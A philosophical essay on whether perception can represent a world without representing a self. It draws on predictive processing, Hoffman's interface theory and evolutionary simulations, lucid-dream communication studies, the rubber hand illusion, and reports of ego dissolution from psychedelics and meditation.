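Neither result would bring back sense data, because two things can look alike without a third, inner thing that has the shape they seem to share. In the comments on the symposium, Mohan Matthen similarly suggests that people may see both the coin's true shape and the angle from which they see it, and that a circle seen from the side may look more like an oval seen face on than like a circle seen face on. That would explain the similarity without an ellipse, but it seems to bring the viewer back into the account, because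 the angle depends on where the viewer is.

### Whether people see themselves along with the world

Nautilus' *This Vision Experiment Resolved a Centuries-Old Philosophical Debate* (2020) quotes the 2020 paper's closing claim: "We do not see the world completely separate from our point of view." The psychologist James Gibson had already made a stronger claim in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), that to perceive the environment is to perceive oneself along with it.

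Gibson's reason was that the light reaching the eyes carries information about both the surroundings and the viewer. The nose and brow frame whatever a person sees. When they walk forward, the scene streams outwards from the point they are heading for. On level ground, the horizon crosses objects at the height of the viewer's eyes, so if it crosses a post halfway up, the post is twice the viewer's eye height. Someone who knew the post's height could therefore work out the viewer's eye height.

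But an agent may receive information without having any state that tracks what the information is about. A person who knows which way the tilted coin was facing can work out the camera's direction from a photograph of the coin, but the camera doesn't represent its own direction. Gibson showed that light carries information about the perceiver, and he had good reason to think that animals use much of it, but it doesn't follow that every perceiver must represent it. Gibson himself wouldn't have put the question this way, because he thought perception didn't need inner representations.

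A defender of his claim could point to the slant. Burge and Burge say that perception represents the coin's orientation relative to the viewer, which sounds like a representation of the viewer. Let c be the direction in which the coin faces in the room, and v the direction from which the viewer looks at it, both measured from the same starting line. The slant is then

s = c − v

If the coin and viewer start lined up, c, v and s are all 0. If someone turns the coin through 60 degrees, c becomes 60, v stays at 0 and s is 60. If instead the viewer walks 60 degrees round the coin in the opposite direction, c stays at 0, v becomes −60 and s is again 60. A visual system that registers only the slant will be in the same state in both cases. It has a variable for how the coin is turned relative to the viewer, but none for where the viewer is.

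Having a viewpoint is therefore only a built-in dependence on the viewer. Because the viewer is always the same, the visual system doesn't have to represent them, just as the Z-landers didn't have to represent Z-land. Matthen's angle of view doesn't change this if it is just the slant.

Self-representation begins when the perceiver has to tell a change in the coin from a change in their own position. This requires something in the perceiver to track v, or at least how v is changing, and that tracking can be wrong. Many people in a stationary train have watched the next train pull out and felt that they were moving, because their visual system attributed the motion to them instead of to the other train. People move almost constantly, so human vision probably involves self-representation nearly all the time, and in that respect Gibson was right about people.

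A perceiver that never moves could do without a model of itself. A machine in a mint, for example, might have a camera bolted above a conveyor belt. Its software estimates the slant of each coin as it tumbles past and calculates the coin's true shape, and the machine pushes oval coins into a bin. The machine acts on its input, and it can misrepresent a coin by misjudging its slant. It sees every coin from a viewpoint, but it has no model of itself. If someone knocked the camera crooked, the pusher might start to miss coins, but nothing in the machine would register that the camera had moved.

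## A dream: the objection that all experience is a fabricated model

The machine in the mint needs light from a real coin before it can represent one, but a person asleep in a dark room can dream of watching a coin roll across a table and feeling themselves reach out to stop it. Their brain produces the coin, the table and the person reaching, with little input from outside.

The fabricated-model objection starts from cases like this:

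1. In a dream, the brain produces a world, and usually a self within it.
2. Waking experience comes from the same machinery.
3. So waking experience is also a model that the brain produces.
4. The self and the world that people experience are two parts of this model.
5. So nobody encounters an external world from which they could tell a self apart.

The argument from hallucination also starts from an experience without an object, but its conclusion is only that a coin is not part of the experience of seeing one. Step 5 goes much further and would undermine the separation claim.

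### Four accounts of the model

Thomas Metzinger (2013), in *Why are dreams interesting for philosophers?*, describes the conscious model of one's own body as transparent, meaning that people don't notice it is a model and so take themselves to be the body it represents. Ordinary dreams are transparent too, so the dreamer takes a dreamed table for a real one. A deliberate daydream is different, because the person knows that they are imagining it.

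In *Being You* (2021), the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls perception a controlled hallucination. On his account, people experience the brain's guesses about what causes its sensory input, including guesses about their own bodies, and the input controls those guesses.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore goes further in *What is it like to be a predictive mental model* (2025). She proposes that the models that bats, people and machines construct are conscious, but that the creatures and machines themselves are not. Instead of asking what it is like to be a bat, as Thomas Nagel did, Blackmore would ask what it is like to be a bat's model of the world, and she answers that it is like whatever the model describes. In her view, a person is also one of these models.

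Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, doubts that the model resembles the world at all. His interface theory compares perception to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon stands for a file that is neither blue nor rectangular. According to *Objects of consciousness*, a lion that someone sees is likewise a symbol that helps our species survive. Whatever in the objective world triggers that symbol almost surely doesn't resemble a lion. *Interfacing consciousness*, a defence of the theory, argues that the probability that a perceived apple exists independently of the perceiver is almost certainly zero.

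None of these accounts quite reaches step 5. Something must control Seth's hallucination and trigger Hoffman's lion. Blackmore's models predict input, though she doesn't discuss where it ultimately comes from. Anyone who wants the conclusion has to derive it from steps 3 and 4.

### The machinery that dreams share with waking life

Some of the evidence for step 2 comes from lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming. Most muscles are paralysed during REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, but the eye muscles are not, so dreamers can send signals by moving their eyes in a pattern agreed beforehand. *The new science of sleep* describes an experiment in which lucid dreamers in a brain scanner signalled that they were about to clench the left hand in the dream, and then the right. Their brain activity during the dreamed movements corresponded closely to the activity during real hand movements.

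This supports step 2 for one simple movement, and the step is plausible more generally. But it supports step 3 only in a weak sense. One printing press can produce both an atlas and a novel with a map of an imaginary island, but that doesn't make the atlas fiction. It also doesn't follow that people see only the model and not the world. The blog Conscious Entities compares that view to the idea that astronomers never see distant planets, only telescope lenses.

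### How input corrects a waking model

The main difference between dreaming and waking is what happens to a mistake. Predictive processing explains this by prediction error. In a simple version, the brain has an estimate m and receives a reading s. It then revises its estimate to

m + K(s − m)

where K is the weight it gives to the error:

K = (uncertainty of the estimate) / (uncertainty of the estimate + uncertainty of the reading)

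Statisticians measure both uncertainties as variances. Suppose someone expects a cup to be 60 cm away, with a variance of 100, and their eyes give a reading of 50 cm, with a variance of 25. Then K is 100/125, or 0.8, and the new estimate is 60 − 0.8 × 10 = 52 cm, with a variance of 20. If a second look gives the same reading, K is 20/45 and the estimate moves to about 51.1 cm.

If the sleeping brain gave outside input a weight of 0.01, the same reading would move the cup's estimated position only from the dreamed 60 cm to 59.9 cm. This simplifies sleep, but it shows how one mechanism could produce both an accurate model and a dream.

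A waking person can also act on the model. *Hierarchical inference and the recapitulating, self-evidencing, slowing brain* lists perception, changes of belief, attention and action among the ways a brain reduces its prediction error. If the model places the cup at 60 cm and the cup is nearer, the person's hand goes past it when they reach, and the missing touch is a further error. A waking model therefore depends on where the cup is in a way that a dream doesn't, which is a good reason to say that the model is about the cup.

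The objector's best reply is that the brain only compares signals inside the head with each other, and never compares its model with the cup.

### Hohwy's boundary and Clark's answer

Hohwy's *The self-evidencing brain* gives the most careful version of this reply. The brain accepts a model because the model explains the brain's sensory input, and that input is also the brain's only evidence for the model. Hohwy concludes that an evidentiary boundary separates the mind from the causes of its input, which include the rest of the body and the environment. iCog reports that Andy Clark compares the brain on this view to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows and have to infer what casts them.

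An evil demon could exploit the boundary by feeding the brain readings of 50 cm when there was no cup, and the formula would still give 52 and then 51.1. Reaching for the cup wouldn't expose the demon, because it could supply the feeling of the handle too. Hohwy (2017), in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, argues that taking action into account doesn't remove this scepticism.

Hohwy connects the boundary with a mathematical idea, the Markov blanket. According to *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, a system's internal states can influence external states only through its active states, and external states can influence internal states only through the system's sensory states. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's software can affect the floor only through the motors, and the floor can affect the software only through the sensors.

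In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark replies that this rule doesn't pick out a single, fixed boundary in living things. A cell has a blanket and so does the whole animal, and a caterpillar rebuilds its boundaries when it becomes a butterfly. Clark thinks this flexibility supports the view that minds extend into the body and the surroundings. *The Markov Blanketed Mind* also disputes that the blanket puts the mind's boundary around the brain.

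Clark has a good case against placing the boundary at the skull, but wherever Clark draws it, a demon on the other side could still supply false input.

A better answer is that Hohwy's scepticism doesn't lead to step 5. He argues that we can't rule out a demon, not that there is one. If there is no demon, the cup is real and the person's estimate of 51.1 cm is nearly right. The separation claim requires that an agent can represent the world correctly, not that it can prove it has done so. For example, a desert ant's home vector can lead it to its nest even though the ant can't prove that the nest exists.

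### Foods, frogs and Hoffman's theorem

Hoffman's version is harder to answer in this way, because he argues that evolution would prevent the model from being accurate. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues compare two strategies. An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensation, then chooses the sensation whose most probable cause is best for it. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy works out each sensation's average payoff across all its possible causes.

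Their example has three foods and two sensations:

| Food | How common it is | Chance of sensation A | Chance of sensation B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

By Bayes' rule, sensation A comes from foods 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. For sensation B, the probabilities are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15. The Truth animal takes A to be food 2 and B to be food 3, so it chooses A. The average payoffs are

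A: (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 13 = 5

B: (3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3) / 15 = 6.6

The Fitness-only animal chooses B and does better, because B is more likely to be the rare food with the large payoff.

Prakash and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. If an animal has n possible sensations, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This minimum is a third with 4 sensations and 98 percent with 101. In a large population, the dominant strategy would eventually drive the other to extinction.

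But the winning animal also has a world model. To calculate 6.6, it needs the probability of each food given sensation B. The losing animal has the same probabilities but ignores all except the largest, so the animal that uses more of its information about the world wins. Prakash and colleagues reply that they used this framework only to compare the strategies fairly, and that real perceptual inference happens in a space of representations that may have nothing in common with the world's structure. That could be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

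The 98 percent figure is also less secure than it looks, because Prakash and colleagues count the ways of pairing the two strategies' choices as if each were equally likely. If sensations are reliable, the most probable cause of a sensation is almost certainly the actual one, and the two strategies will nearly always choose the same thing.

Hoffman's group also ran simulations in which perceptual systems that tracked payoffs outcompeted those that tracked the world. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain the result with the example of a frog that lays eggs in slightly salty pools. The eggs die if there is too much salt or too little. If the frog can see only a few colours, it does best to see very fresh and very salty water as the same colour, meaning "bad", and use the other colours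 for finer differences in how well eggs would survive.

Suppose, though, that the frog also eats larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. It now needs to distinguish the two kinds of pool that looked the same. Berke and colleagues ran simulations in which random perceptual systems competed. The more successful ones left more offspring, and mutations introduced new ones. As the agents were given a larger number of independent goals, the difference between the fittest perception and accurate perception disappeared. The simulations assume that perception stays the same when the goal changes. This seems roughly right for people, since a stick doesn't look very different when someone stops wanting firewood and starts wanting a weapon.

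Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, supplies a proof to go with the simulations. If f(w) is what state w is worth for a particular task, the cost of confusing states w₁ and w₂ depends on

σ² = the average over all tasks of [f(w₁) − f(w₂)]²

Suppose the fresh pool and the salty one are worth 2 each for laying eggs, but 9 and 1 for hunting larvae. If the frog does both equally often, σ², the average squared difference between the pools' values, is (0 + 64)/2 = 32. It is zero only if the pools are equally valuable for every task that matters. Dalla Riva proves that selection favours the distinctions an animal's tasks require, as far as its capacity allows, and Hoffman's result is the special case of a single task.

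Dalla Riva also recounts Anderson's earlier criticism that an animal that sees only "good" and "bad" can tell that its salt level is wrong but not whether it needs more salt or less. Even a single need may therefore require more than perceiving payoffs. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, add that in a changing environment, information that seems useless can raise fitness. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) argues similarly from bees and bats that spatial vision requires accurate internal models because shortcuts would not be enough.

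Simpler perception can still work better for other reasons. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) lists every way of representing a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. An agent that registers only the left digit has one bit of information and can always report that digit correctly. An agent that confuses 00 with 10 but recognises the other two states has 1.5 bits on average, yet can be right about the left digit only 75 percent of the time. The first agent does better because it keeps the distinction needed to report the left digit. Removing distinctions from a representation never improves its best possible score unless information carries a penalty.

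Hoffman's defenders also cite *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, which proves that payoffs almost never preserve structures in the world, such as the order of quantities by size. If five amounts of water have five different payoffs, only one of the 120 possible payoff rankings always puts more water above less. Critics object that nature doesn't choose payoffs at random. Hoffman's group replies in the paper that treating all payoff functions equally is the standard unbiased choice, and that nobody could justify a different one. The critics seem right about this, since a litre of water and a litre plus one drop affect an animal in almost the same way. But bell-shaped payoffs like the frog's are common and do break the order, so Hoffman's group doesn't need random payoffs to make its point about single tasks.

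The philosopher Jonathan Cohen has argued that if perceptions track payoffs, Hoffman has described accurate perception of payoffs. In a response published in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), Hoffman says his group answered this in 2015. He doesn't accept that perception is accurate even about payoffs. He could add that the multi-task results show only that distinctions are preserved and leave the choice of symbols open, so the symbols need not resemble anything. But a representation can be accurate without resembling what it represents. If clicking the icon for a report opens the report and not a photograph, the icon accurately represents something in the computer, whatever its colour.

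Hoffman's theory also threatens the separation claim. Prakash and colleagues define a payoff as depending on the world, the organism, its condition and what it is doing. A frog that saw only payoffs would see a mixture of facts about the pool and facts about itself. If the facts about the frog never changed, the mixture would only be a built-in dependence. But a frog with several goals has to separate the two. It needs one representation of the salt that serves every goal, and some way of registering whether it is hungry or ready to lay eggs. The results that count against Hoffman therefore also give an agent a reason to keep its model of the world separate from its model of itself.

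### A dream with a book and no body

According to step 4, self and world are parts of one model, but the parts can still differ greatly, as the walls and the dot do on the robot vacuum cleaner's map. Metzinger includes a boundary between self and world among the things a system must represent to experience itself as a distinct self. This boundary separates self from world even though it lies inside the model.

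Dreams provide some evidence that the world part of the model can survive the loss of nearly everything in the body part. Metzinger quotes a dreamer who was thinking about problems with an examination and saw an open book and nothing else, apparently not even their own body. Metzinger thinks that in such bodiless dreams the self shrinks to a point in space from which the dreamer sees and thinks.

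It is much less clear that a dream can lose the self altogether. According to *Dreaming and the neurobiology of self*, most dream reports include a dream self around which the events develop. The paper calls "selfless" dreams exceedingly rare and says they generally occur in slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage. But it describes even these as reports of disembodied centres of awareness, which sounds like losing the body but not every kind of self. Metzinger says bodiless dreams are probably rare and mostly lucid. Neither source gives a percentage.

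Estimates for out-of-body experiences illustrate how hard it would be to get a reliable figure. Metzinger cites a review in which an average of 31 percent of people who had had such an experience described themselves as having no body, as if they were "pure consciousness". The average came from six studies, whose figures ranged from 7 to 80 percent. Other people said they had been a point in space, a cloud or a ball of light. Metzinger points out that it isn't clear what the people or the investigators understood by these descriptions, and that some people who chose "pure consciousness" may have experienced being at a point in space.

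Dream reports have similar problems. Researchers usually collect them after waking the sleeper, who may have forgotten or misremembered much of the dream. A person who remembers dreaming of a book, with no one in the dream looking at it, will probably still say "I saw a book".

The philosopher Jennifer Windt defines dreaming as an experience with a sense of being located in space and time, and she considers that sense of location enough for a minimal self. By her definition, an experience during sleep that lacked a minimal self would not count as a dream, so researchers looking for such an experience would have to look beyond dream reports to other experiences during sleep.

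Blackmore's theory makes it easier to separate modelling the world from modelling a self. She describes the brain as building simple, fleeting models early in sensory processing, then models of objects and people, and eventually a model of a self. If each of these models is conscious, some conscious models represent parts of the world and contain no self. It would be difficult to test whether an early visual model is conscious, since it can't report anything, but someone who accepts Blackmore's theory has little reason to think that a conscious model of the world always includes a self.

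### Sums from outside the dream

Lucid dreamers can also receive information from outside while they sleep. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Appel and colleagues, 2021) reports tests on 36 people at laboratories in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Before sleeping, participants learned to answer questions by moving their eyes or facial muscles, but they didn't know which questions would come. During REM sleep, many first signalled that they were in a lucid dream. The experimenters then set simple sums, asked yes-or-no questions, or tested whether the sleeper could tell stimuli apart.

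An American participant who had reported only two previous lucid dreams heard "8 minus 6" and, within three seconds, answered 2 by moving his eyes left and right twice. He gave the same answer when the experimenters repeated the problem. The table compares attempts during signalled lucid dreams with attempts during REM sleep when participants neither signalled a lucid dream nor reported one afterwards.

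| Response | Signalled lucid dreams (158 attempts) | No sign of lucidity (379 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| Wrong | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Unclear | 17.7% | 2.9% |
| None | 60.1% | 96.6% |

Six people gave all 29 correct answers, so this ability is rare. But clear answers were correct almost six times as often as they were wrong, which guessing is unlikely to explain. In 26 of the 29 cases, three independent experts all agreed that the participant was in REM sleep. Konkoly and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the brain might be closer to waking than these standard measures can show.

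Some participants heard the questions as if they came from outside the dream, while others heard them through something in it, such as a radio. The brain had made up the radio, but a dreamer who correctly answered a sum heard through it had represented something outside the dream. So even a scene that the brain has largely invented can contain accurate information about the world. The participants' sense of themselves wasn't wholly invented either, since they remembered what they had agreed to do before they fell asleep.

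A sleeping German participant received flashes of coloured light that spelled out "4 minus 0" in Morse code. He signalled 4, but after waking he said that he had heard "4 plus 0". His answer was right by luck, and the researchers could identify the mistake because they had a record of the message. Someone who accepts step 5 has trouble explaining how the record could reveal a mistake, because the dream and the record would both be parts of a model, and nothing outside it could make either of them wrong.

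Ordinary dreamers hardly ever answered, which suggests that most dreams are almost as closed to the outside as the objection assumes. But this also makes waking life look less like a dream, since people who are awake can easily answer 8 minus 6.

### Evidence about brains

A more basic difficulty is that the objection undermines its own evidence for step 2. That evidence comes from brain scanners, sleep laboratories and reports from people who have woken up, and researchers learned about all of these by perceiving them. If everything people perceive is fabricated and gives them no information about an external world, then this evidence gives them no information about brains, and they have no reason to believe that brains produce dreams.

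Critics have made the same complaint about Hoffman. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* says his group's thesis leads to solipsism, the view that one can know only one's own mind, and calls the thesis self-contradictory.

The best reply is to treat the argument as a reductio, which assumes a claim in order to show that it leads to its own rejection. The published version of the theorem, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), takes this form. It assumes that perception involves inference to states of the objective world, and argues that evolution would then favour animals that make no attempt to estimate the true state. Someone could defend the argument from dreaming in the same way. The objector can assume, without having to believe it, that we can trust science, and argue that we must then accept that experience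 is a model and so can't trust it as a source of knowledge about the world.

A reductio avoids the charge of self-contradiction, but it shows only that the assumptions can't all be true, not which one to give up. In the argument from dreaming, the weakest assumption is that a model the brain produces can't be accurate about anything outside the brain. The cup and the sums give good reasons to reject that assumption, whereas giving up all of brain science would also remove the evidence for step 2. Hoffman's theorem is in a slightly better position, since it is mathematics and doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight. But applying it to humans requires evidence that they evolved, which people got by looking at fossils and living animals.

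The objector can fall back on the weaker claim that perception gets enough of the world's structure right for people to build scanners but misleads them about what things are like in themselves. Colours, for example, may belong more to the model than to the apple. Even if this is right, it is compatible with the separation claim. A street map that prints every road in yellow and leaves out the traveller can still get the traveller to the station.

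## A rubber hand and reports of losing the self

A map can show a place without showing the person using it, but it is less clear whether a person's experience can lose the self and still present a world. Some people report having had such an experience, usually after taking a drug or during deep meditation. Laboratory experiments produce a smaller change, in which people come to feel that an object outside their body is part of it.

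In 1998, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen sat ten people at a table, each with the left arm hidden behind a screen and a life-sized rubber left arm in full view. While each participant looked at the rubber hand, the experimenters stroked it and the hidden hand with two small paintbrushes, matching the timing as closely as they could. After 10 minutes, participants said they had seemed to feel the visible brush instead of the hidden one. When describing the experience in their own words, eight of the ten spoke of the rubber hand as theirs.

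A further experiment measured where people felt their hidden hand was. With their eyes closed, they slid the right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with the left index finger. After the matched stroking, they stopped an average of 23 mm closer to the rubber hand than before. A control group whose strokes were slightly out of time shifted 13 mm the other way. The first group reported the illusion for 42 percent of the stroking period, and the control group for 7 percent. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* (2026) therefore distinguishes between effects on whose hand the rubber hand seems to be, where the arm seems to be and where the touch seems to fall.

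### Inferring which hand is one's own

The usual explanation is that the brain works out which body is its own partly by checking whether sight and touch match. Slater and Ehrsson (2022) describe this in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* as an inference about whether what a person sees and what they feel have a common cause.

Suppose the brushes move about once a second. If the seen and felt strokes were unrelated, they would fall within a twentieth of a second of each other about 10 percent of the time. If they had a common cause, they might do so 90 percent of the time. Each match then multiplies the odds of a common cause by 0.9/0.1 = 9, just as each reading did for the hidden bit. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, four matches give

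9⁴ / 1,000 ≈ 6.6

or odds of nearly 7 to 1 in favour. Each mismatch divides the odds by 9, so strokes that are out of time keep them low. Real brains seem to need more evidence than this, since the illusion usually takes 10 to 15 seconds to begin. The inference also differs from an ordinary belief, because participants know throughout that the hand is rubber.

### How much of the illusion is suggestion

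Participants can also guess what the experimenter hopes to find. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) proposed that some people then produce the expected experience without realising it. They would really have the experience, just as a hypnotised person can feel an imaginary mosquito land on their hand. If this contributes to the illusion, people who respond strongly to hypnotic suggestion should report a stronger feeling that the rubber hand is theirs.

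Lush and colleagues gave 353 students a minute of matched strokes and a minute of unmatched ones. Participants rated statements such as "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand" from −3 to 3. Among the 124 who received no hint about what to expect, the average rating was 0.9 for matched strokes and −0.7 for unmatched ones. Across the whole sample, ratings for matched strokes were 0.57 higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of hypnotisability. Hypnotisability accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in those ratings, but only 2 percent of the variation in where people felt their hand to be.

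But hypnotisability predicted ratings just as well when the strokes didn't match. Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues took this as a sign that hypnotisability affects how people answer questions in general (*No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, 2022). When they subtracted each person's rating for unmatched strokes from the rating for matched ones, the difference was not significantly related to hypnotisability. Even the least suggestible quarter of participants reported a stronger illusion when the strokes matched. Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari had found a similar difference between matched and unmatched stroking in 21 highly hypnotisable people and 19 who were hard to hypnotise (*The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis provides new insights into the sense of body ownership*, 2020).

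Lush and Seth (2022), in *Reply to: No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, answered that the subtraction removes suggestion only if people expect the same thing in both conditions, but most expect the illusion when the strokes match. That expectation could lead a suggestible person to feel the illusion and a less suggestible person to give the answer that seems expected. Lush and Seth also analysed the statement about ownership separately. Its average rating was only 0.7, and their model predicted a rating of 1 or more only for the most hypnotisable 31 percent of participants.

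The original study can't show how much expectation matters, because its attempt to change expectations failed. Lush and colleagues told some participants that the illusion would be strongest with unmatched strokes, but the participants didn't come to expect this. Slater and Ehrsson instead used the expectations that participants had stated beforehand, and found that adding these to a statistical model improved its predictions almost not at all. In the model, matching the strokes had about as much effect as 2.6 extra points of hypnotisability, and few people in the sample were that far apart.

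Newer experiments make expectation a less likely explanation. In *Conscious awareness, sensory integration, and evidence accumulation in bodily self-perception* (Lanfranco, Katyal and colleagues, 2025), robots tapped each participant's hidden hand and two rubber hands. They tapped one rubber hand in time with the real hand and the other between 18 and 150 milliseconds out of time. The 32 participants had to say which rubber hand felt more like their own, and they chose the synchronised one more often than chance once the difference reached 31 milliseconds.

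When the researchers turned the rubber hands through 90 degrees, which normally abolishes the illusion, participants' choices fell to chance. The timing differences were the same, so judging by timing alone should still have worked. The match between sight and touch therefore probably affects which hand feels like one's own, while suggestion probably inflates some people's ratings.

During the illusion, the participant still sees almost the same scene of a table, a brush and a rubber hand, but now experiences the rubber hand as part of their own body rather than as an outside object. The felt position of the hidden hand is a case of self-representation, and the experiment shows that it can be wrong by a couple of centimetres. The self hasn't disappeared, though, since participants may be mistaken about which hand the brush is touching but don't wonder who is feeling the touch.

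### A self that exists only as a model

Thomas Metzinger's book *Being No One* (2003) claims that there are no such things as selves, as his interviewers summarise it in the interview *Splendor and misery of self-models* (Metzinger, Limanowski and Millière, 2018). According to the theory, an organism's brain contains a model of the whole organism, including its body, feelings and thoughts. This model is transparent, so the organism takes itself to be the self that the model describes.

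Metzinger denies that an inner substance has the experiences, but he accepts that the organism exists. Someone could therefore agree with him about the brain and still say that the self is the organism, much as the dot on a vacuum cleaner's map stands for a real machine. Day and Zahavi (2026), in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, complain that it is mainly people who want to deny that selves exist who define a self as a substance. But this dispute over the word makes little difference to whether a model of the world can exist without a model of the self.

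On Metzinger's theory, the self is the content of one part of a larger model, so that part could in principle stop working while the rest continued, as when an engineer deletes the dot and keeps the walls. If the self were instead the thing that has all of a person's experiences, losing it would end experience altogether. Even on Metzinger's theory, though, the human brain may not be able to lose its model of the self and keep the rest. He also thinks that when people attend to an object, their brains represent how they are related to it. If people can't experience an object without representing this relation, losing the self might mean losing the experience of the object too.

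In a 2009 paper, he and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke also proposed that a minimal conscious self needs only an experienced location in space and time, identification with whatever is at that location, and a perspective in the geometrical sense. It doesn't need control over action or, as in bodiless dreams, a body. The perspective alone would be only built-in dependence, like the viewpoint from which someone sees the tilted coin. So an experience without a self could still show a room from one corner, as long as it didn't represent someone in that corner.

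### Losing the body, the life story or everything

People who have taken psychedelics such as LSD or psilocybin give the most dramatic reports of losing the self. Researchers call this ego dissolution and often measure it with the Ego-Dissolution Inventory, in which people rate eight statements, including "I lost all sense of ego", from 0 to 100. Day and Zahavi object that none of the statements explains what "self" or "ego" means. Someone who answers 80 might have forgotten their worries, stopped feeling their legs or lost all awareness of themselves.

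The philosopher Raphaël Millière offers a more precise scheme. He distinguishes an embodied sense of self, which includes awareness of one's body and location, from a narrative one, which includes thoughts about oneself and the ability to revisit one's past and imagine one's future. He argues that drugs can disrupt or remove either, and that in some cases every form of self-consciousness is lost. In a longer list, he separates six forms:

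- thinking of oneself as oneself
- being aware of one's location as one's own
- experiencing one's body as one's own
- experiencing one's bodily actions as one's own
- experiencing one's thoughts and other mental states as one's own
- experiencing one's mental actions as one's own

Day and Zahavi used this list to sort 411 written accounts of experiences with 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic. All but two came from the website Erowid. They found descriptions of ego dissolution in 223 accounts, or 54 percent. The table shows the kinds of change they identified, and one account can appear in several rows.

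| Change in self-consciousness | Share of the 411 accounts |
|---|---|
| No longer thinking of oneself as oneself | 5.6% |
| Thoughts or mental actions no longer one's own | 2.2% |
| Losing one's place in space or time | 15.6% |
| Body or bodily actions no longer one's own | 9.5% |
| A stronger or expanded sense of self | 12.9% |
| Nearly every form of self-consciousness gone | 16.8% |

The figures for losses may be too low, because some people may have lost awareness of their body without mentioning it. The figures also don't isolate the drug's effect, since 100 of the accounts involved other substances.

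People who lose awareness of their bodies can still experience something that looks like part of a world. One person reported seeing a mandala, a symmetrical design, and no longer feeling any body. Others remained aware of their bodies but felt them merge with their surroundings, so the surroundings must have been part of the experience too. These accounts resemble the dream of a book with no body in front of it, and they give reasonable support to the idea that people can still experience a scene after they stop feeling that they have a body.

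Losing one's life story need not mean losing the world either. John Perry's imaginary amnesiac has forgotten his whole past but still sees the library around him. The drug reports separate the two less clearly. In one that Day and Zahavi quote, the writer lost all sense of identity and of the surroundings together, so the report can't show that only the personal story had gone.

The accounts that suggest a total loss of self also describe the least experience of a world. Millière and another philosopher, Chris Letheby, both rely on the writer Michael Pollan's description of taking 5-MeO-DMT. Pollan says his "I" was blown to pieces, but also that no reality or point of reference remained. Letheby also cites someone who felt infinite bliss and saw nothing, not even blackness. In another account, the writer puts a question mark beside "I" and "my" until the world begins to return, then switches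 to exclamation marks when describing reaching out to one of the people keeping watch.

This makes reports of losing the self totally poor evidence about whether a world can be experienced without a self. If Pollan had no self-consciousness, his experience would show that consciousness can exist without it, but not that he could have watched a coin roll across a table in that state.

Depersonalisation disrupts a person's experience of the world much less. People with this condition feel detached from their bodies, thoughts or actions, as if they were watching them from outside. In derealisation, a person's surroundings seem unreal. Psychiatrists treat the two as parts of one disorder but will diagnose it when a person has only one, which suggests that the usual feeling of being oneself and the usual feeling of being in a real world can be lost separately. But people with depersonalisation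 generally know that the hand that feels strange is theirs, so they still represent it as their own, even though having it feels different.

### What meditators report

Meditation might offer clearer evidence than drugs, which disturb so much at once. In *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) surveyed meditators online in five languages about experiences of "pure awareness". Of the 3,627 responses to their 92 questions, 1,403 were usable. The median age was 52, about 77 percent of participants meditated regularly, and 84 percent did not regularly use psychoactive substances. The most common practices were Vipassana (44 percent) and Zen (35 percent).

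Gamma and Metzinger used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer in similar ways. *Validation of the Awareness Atlas* reports 12 such groups in the questionnaire, including one called "emptiness and non-egoic awareness". Meditators therefore describe awareness without an ego often enough for it to form part of a recognisable pattern. But the pattern combines it with emptiness, so it may have the same limitation as Pollan's account, with little of the world left to experience. The survey also can't show how common such experiences are among people in general, because Gamma and Metzinger specifically sought meditators who could describe them.

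It is also unclear whether meditation and drugs produce the same state. Smigielski, Kometer and colleagues (2019) noted in *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin in a mindfulness group retreat* that descriptions of the two sound alike, but that no experimental data supported the comparison. Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2018) found few attempts to connect research on meditation with research on psychedelics in *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness*.

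Expectation may be a bigger problem for reports of losing the self than for the rubber hand illusion. Many meditators know that Buddhist teachers speak of "no-self", and people who take 5-MeO-DMT may have read others' accounts of it. Lush and colleagues suggest that expectation can shape almost any experience that hypnotic suggestion can produce. Researchers can easily create a control condition for the rubber hand by brushing the real and fake hands out of time, but nobody has an equally simple way to give people a meditation retreat without the ideas that go with it.

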